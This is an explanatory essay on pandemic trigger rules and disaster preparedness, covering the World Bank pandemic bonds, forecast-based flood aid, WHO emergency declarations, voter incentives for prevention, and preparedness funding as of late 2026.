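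Meenan adds that the bonds could easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. Nonpayment was more likely because all seven of the conditions he counts had to be met at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being met in a real pandemic, all seven would be met only 48 percent of the time.

Critics disagree about who wanted such strict terms. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reports that Olga Jonas of the Harvard Global Health Institute blamed the need to attract investors by making a payout less likely. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, because it made their risk harder to understand. He thinks it may have been meant to lower the premiums. The negotiations were private, so neither explanation is certain.

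The bonds had already failed to pay for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. Their rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda. The cash fund, whose payments depended on people's judgement, paid $61.4 million for this epidemic and an earlier one in 2018. Discretion was faster than the automatic rule here because the rule's conditions did not match the danger.

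Nobody has shown how much harm the late payment in 2020 did. The Bank had already committed billions of dollars to poor countries' response, and the bond money came to only about $3 million per country. The Center for Global Development argues that the Bank did not need the insurance because its lending regularly changed by more than $430 million from one year to the next. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, but one payout is not enough to show that the insurance was a good purchase. When donors bought it, they could expect to break even only if the average payout was at least a quarter of the $425 million in coverage.

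Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake", as *The devil’s in the detail* recounts. According to *Consider inequality*, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

Similar insurance has worked better for earthquakes. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced within hours that it would pay, because the payout depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude, which can be measured almost immediately. Nobody can measure how large an epidemic will become from its first few weeks.

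### Aid released on flood and drought forecasts

Humanitarian agencies have used trigger rules more successfully for floods. Researchers have compared people who received early aid with similar people who did not, and these comparisons are better evidence than there is for any of the pandemic rules.

In 2020, a United Nations emergency fund agreed to pay agencies to deliver aid along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before a severe flood hit. The agencies would start preparing when a ten-day forecast gave at least a 50 percent chance of such a flood, and would act when a five-day forecast put the river well above its danger level. Forecasts met both conditions in the first half of July. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

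Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared these households with others the agency had meant to help but could not pay, largely because of problems with mobile-money accounts. Households that received the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better and had lost fewer possessions. Families without working accounts may have been worse off to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit. And because the comparison families received no cash, the study cannot show that $53 before a flood does more good than $53 afterwards.

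In 2022, the International Rescue Committee tested the timing of cash aid in northeastern Nigeria by randomly choosing which households would receive it before a flood and which would receive it afterwards. Households paid early reported taking more steps to protect themselves, as early payment is meant to encourage.

Early action has also been studied in slower disasters. Before the worst of Mongolia's 2017–18 winter, the Red Cross gave herders cash and supplies for their animals, using a risk map that took account of the previous summer's drought. Clemens Gros and colleagues compared these herders with similar ones who had not received the aid, and found that those who had received it lost fewer animals of some kinds, though not of every kind.

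In northern Kenya, insurers pay herders when satellites show that pasture has dried up. Sarah Janzen and Michael Carter studied the payments for the 2011 drought, using randomly distributed discount coupons to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between buyers and non-buyers. Insured families were less likely to expect to sell animals or cut meals. The payment came too late in the drought to count as early aid, but later contracts paid sooner, while herders could still buy fodder.

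Forecasters can check a river model against decades of floods, and paying out cash before a flood does not change the height of the river. Epidemic forecasters have far fewer past cases to learn from, and an epidemic's course depends on how people respond to it. The success of early payouts for floods is therefore only modest evidence that the same approach would work for a new virus.

### WHO's emergency declaration

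WHO's main alarm is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define this as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts and weighing the scientific evidence and the risk of spread. The regulations set no numerical threshold, so careful people can disagree about the same outbreak, as the committee did when it split evenly in January 2020.

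The Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January, a week after that split and a month after WHO learned of the outbreak. The committee advised every country to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, but many governments were slow to do so. It also advised against restricting travel, which governments largely ignored. The United States suspended entry for most recent visitors to China on 31 January, and dozens of other countries also brought in restrictions.

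An alarm that is either on or off can make people calmer while it is off. South Korea and Taiwan had begun to act before WHO declared an emergency, but the British government later used the lack of a declaration as an excuse. When The Sunday Times criticised it for not reacting to a study published on 24 January, the government replied that WHO had not yet declared an emergency, as Tom Chivers reported on UnHerd.

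WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, but that word had no legal force under the Regulations at the time. Countries agreed in 2024 to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", and the change took effect in September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the new text. A communicable disease qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

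- it is spreading widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action across governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to declare a pandemic emergency, so the Director-General could do so before hospitals fill up. But the new level requires almost nothing of countries beyond what the older level does. At both levels, the Director-General issues recommendations that do not bind governments and that expire after three months unless WHO extends them. Countries must help one another when asked, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". WHO has firmer duties, such as assessing whether countries can get the vaccines and equipment they need,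 and these also apply at both levels.

Countries rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" for outbreaks that needed a response but did not yet qualify as an international emergency. The new alert level is therefore higher than an international emergency, although the complaint about early 2020 was that governments had acted too late.

Declaring a pandemic emergency may matter more under the separate WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, because the declaration would be tied to a specific action. During such an emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. But countries are still negotiating the annex that sets out this system, and they plan to present it to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic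 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

*Update from the World Health Organization* lists the amended Regulations as in force for 184 of 197 participating countries. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy rejected the amendments, apparently for political reasons. Several others, including Germany and Canada, rejected them at first because their parliaments had to approve them.

The response to an epidemic still depends heavily on local conditions that an emergency declaration cannot change, as Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows. In August 2026, the expert committee called the epidemic's rapid growth "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By then, Uganda had gone more than a month without a new case. By 17 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola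 disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The next day, the Director-General decided that the epidemic was still an international emergency. WHO names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

### Forecasts as a signal

A trigger rule can use a forecast as its signal. An agency could list its precautions in order of cost, use the cost-loss rule to set the probability at which it would take each one, and publish the list. An official would then only need to check the latest forecast, without having to argue that a pandemic was likely.

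The size of a precaution can also depend on the forecast. The superforecaster Tom Liptay told Chivers that a government should "prepare for the 95% outcome", not the 50 percent one. This is right if running short is much worse than having too much. Suppose each unused mask wastes $1 and each missing mask does $19 of harm. The government should keep ordering until there is only a 5 percent chance of running out, because at that point the expected waste from another mask equals the harm it is expected to prevent.

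An agency that acts on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. Suppose an epidemic has a 20 percent chance of becoming severe if the agency does nothing and a 5 percent chance if it acts, and the agency has promised to act if the forecast reaches 10 percent. If forecasters expect it to act, they will say 5 percent and it will do nothing, but if they expect it to do nothing, they will say 20 percent and it will act. Either way, the forecast is wrong because the agency does the opposite of what the forecasters expected. The agency can avoid this by asking how likely a severe epidemic would be if it did nothing, but once it acts, nobody can check the answer.

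Small probabilities are hard to check. If a panel gave each of 100 independent events a 3 percent chance and the true chance was 6 percent, there would still be about a one in seven chance that three or fewer happened. The panel would then look well calibrated even though the true risk was twice its estimate. Pandemics are too rare to provide anywhere near 100 tests, so an agency has to judge a panel mostly on its record with other questions.

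Few governments have tied forecasts of this kind to decisions. In 2003, the US Defense Department planned a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it before it opened when senators objected to betting on terrorism. During the pandemic, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament to help Virginia's health department and its modellers plan. Such projects can show whether forecasts were accurate, but to show that the forecasts improved decisions, researchers would need to compare those decisions with what officials would have done without the forecasts.

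Austin, Texas, moved between alert stages based on thresholds of daily hospital admissions. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated many possible epidemics to find thresholds that would protect intensive care with as few days of strict measures as possible. The simulations are a good reason to prefer these thresholds to arbitrary ones, but the researchers assumed that the public and officials would follow the plan.

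### Wrong, hidden and ignored signals

A rule written for known dangers can fail even when one of them occurs, and it may not fit a new danger, such as an unfamiliar virus. In 2016, Malawi had a severe drought, but the model used by African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, estimated too little damage for a payout. The model was based on slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had switched to a faster-maturing kind. The pool corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, months after Malawi had declared an emergency.

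Designers can reduce this danger by using several simple signals and acting when any one of them appears. Suppose three independent signals each have an 80 percent chance of catching a real epidemic in time and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year.

| Rule | Catches a real epidemic | False alarm in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Act when all three signals appear | 51% | 0.1% |
| Act when any signal appears | 99% | 27% |

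The second rule suits inexpensive precautions such as checking supplies, but probably not closing schools. A fund can also keep some money for people to spend at their discretion, as the World Bank's facility did. That would at least cover dangers that the rule's writers did not foresee.

People may also hide a signal. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. A government that expects travel bans may report cases late, and a district that wants to avoid a lockdown may test fewer people. The Regulations partly address this by letting WHO use unofficial reports and requiring governments to respond within 24 hours when WHO asks about them. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, the 2024 text says WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries; the old text said "may". The Regulations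 set no penalty for governments that stay silent. Signals from outside the affected country, such as the case Thailand found in a traveller on 13 January 2020, are harder to suppress.

Leaders can also ignore a rule, or change it when they dislike the result. In March 2021, Germany's federal and state leaders agreed on restrictions for districts with more than 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people, but several states did not apply them consistently. The federal parliament responded with the April law, which took that choice away from the states. In Texas, by contrast, the governor had already barred cities from requiring masks when Austin reached its highest alert stage in August 2021, so the city could only ask people to wear them.

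## Keeping up preparedness between emergencies

A trigger rule is useful only if the staff, laboratories and supplies it depends on still exist when the signal appears. Governments have to pay for these in years without an emergency, and may neglect them for much the same reasons that individuals neglect slow-building risks. The benefit may come long after the officials who approved the spending have left office. If a pandemic had a 3 percent chance of starting in any year, 89 percent of ministers serving a four-year term would not see one start while in office. When a response succeeds in stopping an outbreak early, people can also easily mistake the warning for a false alarm.

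### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give politicians a reason to prevent disasters. For about 3,100 counties, they combined records of federal disaster spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated whether the president's party gained votes in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties, and adjusted for national changes from one election to the next.

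Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. On average, the party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

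Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much preparedness spending saves. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or about $49 million, which is about $7 for every dollar spent. Counting later cycles too, with allowances for interest and wear, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. The $7 estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose, and the next project in line would probably save less.

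Some of the results suggest an explanation other than the myopia in the paper's title. Short-sighted voters should give extra credit for spending just before an election, but these voters did not. They also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may have responded more to who received the money than to whether it was spent on relief or preparedness.

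COVID-19 relief may have brought a similar reward. According to the Cato Institute, incumbents and their parties won 90 percent of elections for governor and the Senate during the pandemic, up from 81 percent in the years before. The institute attributes the increase to federal aid, but other causes, such as a preference for familiar leaders in an emergency, could also explain it.

### What voters say they want

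If voters never hear about prevention, they may want it but not reward it in elections. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, therefore asked 2,932 Americans directly in a 2021 survey. Of these, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities even of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

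The respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. But the survey told respondents what each governor had done, and real voters seldom know what their governor has done about prevention.

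To check whether people vote the way they say they would, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness and found 11 legislative referendums. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. With so few cases, one more defeat would have erased the difference, but the results do show that voters do not always reject preventive measures.

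In 2006, 64 percent of California voters agreed to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Gilens and colleagues treat the vote as evidence that people will pay for prevention. Healy and Malhotra point out that experts had already warned about California's levees, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Both can be right if voters already supported the spending but politicians asked for the money only after a disaster had made the danger vivid.

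Support for prevention may also fade. In surveys by Gilens and colleagues, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, about twice as much as support for relief did, though people still preferred prevention. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named flood protection as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent of voters named it as their top concern in mid-2008. Asking for one concern instead of two priorities exaggerates the fall, and some people may not have named flood protection because they thought the repairs were well under way.

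Living through a disaster does not seem to create lasting demand for prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, a far larger share than the government does. People affected by disasters gave no more than others, whether exposure was measured by self-reports or local damage records. More patient people gave slightly more. These results are some evidence against Weber's claim that personal experience of harm is the best motive for protection, although she was writing mainly about worry and personal precautions.

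Information had a clearer effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, which raised the average share for preparedness from about 44 to 50 percent. Weller and Jamieson (2023), in *Correcting Myopia*, found a similar effect for public health. In two experiments with more than 3,400 people during the pandemic, evidence that preparedness works made people more supportive, including those who had thought public health programmes ineffective.

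Voters may reward prevention less than relief partly because they doubt it will work. Hartmann argues this in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, based on an experiment in rural Malawi in which people chose between imaginary candidates and favoured those who had provided relief. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If so, they may neglect prevention or fund it without telling anyone, and so never win the votes that would show them their mistake.

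### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

Politicians can also lose by acting. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new influenza virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested it had infected about 230 soldiers there. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

The pandemic never came. By the time vaccinations began in October, the virus had caused no known outbreak outside the base. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people before the government suspended the programme in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 cases. Insurers had refused to cover the vaccine, so the government had accepted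 liability and had to pay compensation. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, lost his job.

The following year, a new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they report that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans. If a vaccine could prevent half that many deaths, vaccination would save an expected 700 lives even at a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, at under $200,000 each. Under the cost-loss rule, Ford had good reason to order the vaccine.

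During the 1976 swine flu scare, the US government could have made a vaccine and stored it in case of another outbreak, rather than starting vaccinations in October. By then, eight months without further spread had made a pandemic much less likely, and any side effects would harm healthy people. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to use it, without setting a point at which they would reconsider.

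American officials drew on that lesson in 2009, when they made separate decisions about whether to develop, buy and use a vaccine against another new influenza virus. This was a useful improvement, and it suggests that a false alarm need not make a government passive. But officials could also see from Sencer's dismissal that acting on a small probability could cost them their jobs.

### The criticism of WHO after 2009

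WHO declared the new H1N1 flu virus a pandemic in June 2009. Governments bought vaccines in case it was severe, but most people who caught it had a mild illness. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Countries had confirmed only about 18,500 deaths by the time WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010. A later study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people died in the first year, most of them under 65. WHO was therefore right to warn of a pandemic, although it was less severe than governments had feared.

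In 2010, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The BMJ reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic influenza. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee secret, which encouraged suspicion. An international review chaired by Fineberg then found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and WHO's failure to give a consistent measure of the disease's severity.

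This episode may partly explain why France later neglected its mask stockpile. The state had about 1.7 billion masks around 2009 and well under 200 million at the start of 2020. In between, critics mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying too much. But the government also handed some responsibility for masks to employers and destroyed old stock, so ridicule was at most one cause.

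The effect of the 2010 complaints on WHO is also uncertain. WHO did not declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, months after the outbreak became known, and some critics thought the complaints had made it timid. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 contain other reasons for the delay, such as the fear of angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

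### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

People respond less to warnings after false alarms, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it, and they were less frightened by the next threat.

Evidence from real warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when most tornado warnings were false alarms. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed people in the Carolinas after two hurricane threats in one summer and found that an earlier false alarm made little difference to whether they evacuated. People may forgive an occasional false alarm about a hurricane they watched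 approach on television more easily than a long series of false tornado warnings.

A moderate cry-wolf effect would not justify waiting for certainty. In the earlier example of ten dangers, acting every time cost 10 units and saved 25. Even if false alarms made the precautions a fifth less effective, they would still save 20 units, twice the cost.

Officials can also reduce the effect by stating probabilities. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to treat roads before a possible frost. Telling them the chance of freezing improved their decisions, while modestly reducing false alarms made little difference. A health minister who announces a 10 percent chance of disaster is also telling the public that the disaster probably won't happen.

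### Making distant risks felt

Making people feel the danger is one way to maintain support between emergencies. Weber recommends presenting future harm as concrete and close to home, so a record of frozen lakes can work better than a temperature graph. But she warns that people may have a limited capacity for worry, and that a single precaution may relieve that worry.

Her example of limited worry outside the laboratory is the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when growing fear of terrorism seemed to reduce concern about the environment. COVID-19 was a better test, and the results mostly contradicted the idea. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found no fall in concern about climate change. A later study by Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, found that the pandemic drew attention away from climate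 change without reducing worry about it. Preparedness may still suffer, because ministers are unlikely to fund protection against a danger they are not thinking about.

The evidence that people stop after one action is suggestive. Weber cites radiologists who often stopped searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality. She also reports that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (r = −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (r = −0.47), but a farmer with stored grain may need insurance less. That explanation applies less well to a government that buys a large stock of vaccine and then neglects its laboratories, because it still needs the laboratories to detect the next virus.

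Frightening messages change behaviour somewhat. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, and when they recommended an action people had to take only once. Preparedness requires spending every year, so fear may be more useful for starting a programme than for maintaining it.

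### Bodies that need no public alarm

The alternative is to leave decisions about preparedness to people who will keep preparing even when the public isn't worried. Sunstein has long argued for shielding policy from public fear. In a 1999 article, he and Timur Kuran described "availability cascades", in which a frightening story makes a danger seem more likely, people repeat the story because others do, and politicians feel they must respond. They proposed stronger scientific review and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that governments should follow the public's values but not its factual mistakes, and should use cost-benefit analysis to distinguish the two.

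His main concern was overreaction, but an agency that doesn't have to follow the public mood could also keep laboratories open through a long calm, just as it could refuse to spend billions on a trivial danger during a panic.

Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that values and factual beliefs are not easy to separate, because what people fear depends partly on how they think society should work. Someone who distrusts large companies may fear nuclear power for that reason, and an expert who dismisses the fear as a mistake also overrides a political view. Sunstein replied that much of this cultural influence works through ordinary errors, such as relying on what one's friends believe.

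The objection is stronger for closing schools than for storing test kits. How many kits to store is largely a technical question once a legislature has decided how much protection it wants. Closing schools burdens some people for the benefit of others, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes that decision. Experts can also be wrong, as Sunstein's own February 2020 column shows, and officials whom voters cannot remove may take longer to admit their mistakes.

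The Netherlands shows that protected funding can be democratic. Its regional water boards, most of whose members are elected, levy their own taxes to maintain dikes. National law sets safety standards and requires regular inspections. The system does not depend on anyone remembering the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people. Public support may be harder to sustain for disease laboratories, though, because few people ever see them at work, whereas Dutch voters can see the dikes.

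Legislatures can also undo the protection they create. In 2004, the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, so that manufacturers could count on a buyer. It diverted some of the money to other purposes within the ten years, then returned to yearly budgets and provided $255 million for 2014, less than half the earlier yearly average.

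Independent audits may help if they test what a system can do. The index that ranked the UK second in the world for pandemic readiness in 2019 did not reflect how little testing capacity the country had. Exercise Cygnus came closer to such a test, but nobody made the government fix the weaknesses it exposed. An auditor would need the power to publish such findings and to require ministers to answer by a fixed date.

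### Preparedness in late 2026

Governments have created several new institutions since COVID-19, but some remain unfinished or short of money. Countries cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, until they adopt its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

| Date | Progress on the Pandemic Agreement |
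|---|---|
| December 2021 | Countries agree to negotiate |
| 20 May 2025 | The World Health Assembly adopts the agreement without the annex |
| 1 May 2026 | Negotiators end their last session before the deadline without a finished annex |
| May 2026 | The Assembly extends the talks, with a new deadline of May 2027 |
| 14–18 September 2026 | Negotiators discuss the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" without reaching consensus |
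| 13 November 2026 | WHO reports that countries still aim to finish by May 2027 |

The May 2026 dates come from WHO (2026) and PAHO, its regional office for the Americas. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates in September saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of vaccines in return for sharing samples, so the delay partly reflects conflicting interests rather than lost attention alone. But if the annex is ready in May 2027, more than five years will have passed since countries agreed to negotiate.

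Pandemic preparedness still gets political attention. In autumn 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on it (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 13 October 2026). A July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". Such a declaration does not commit governments to any spending, which may help explain the wide support.

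Money for preparedness is harder to find. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, was set up that year to help these countries prepare. According to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026), the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. That is about 5 percent of the estimated extra need for one year.

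Donors have cut health aid in general. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) describes the 2025 cuts as unprecedented in scale and speed. They also reduced funding for programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which kill millions of people every year. Fading memories of COVID-19 therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts funding for both global health and crisis preparedness while raising defence spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*). At the World Health Summit in October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders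 Urge*). The companies would profit from larger stockpiles, but the proposal has some logic, since countries routinely pay for armies in peacetime. It could, however, lead governments to favour vaccines for their own populations over laboratories abroad, even though the next outbreak may begin in another country.
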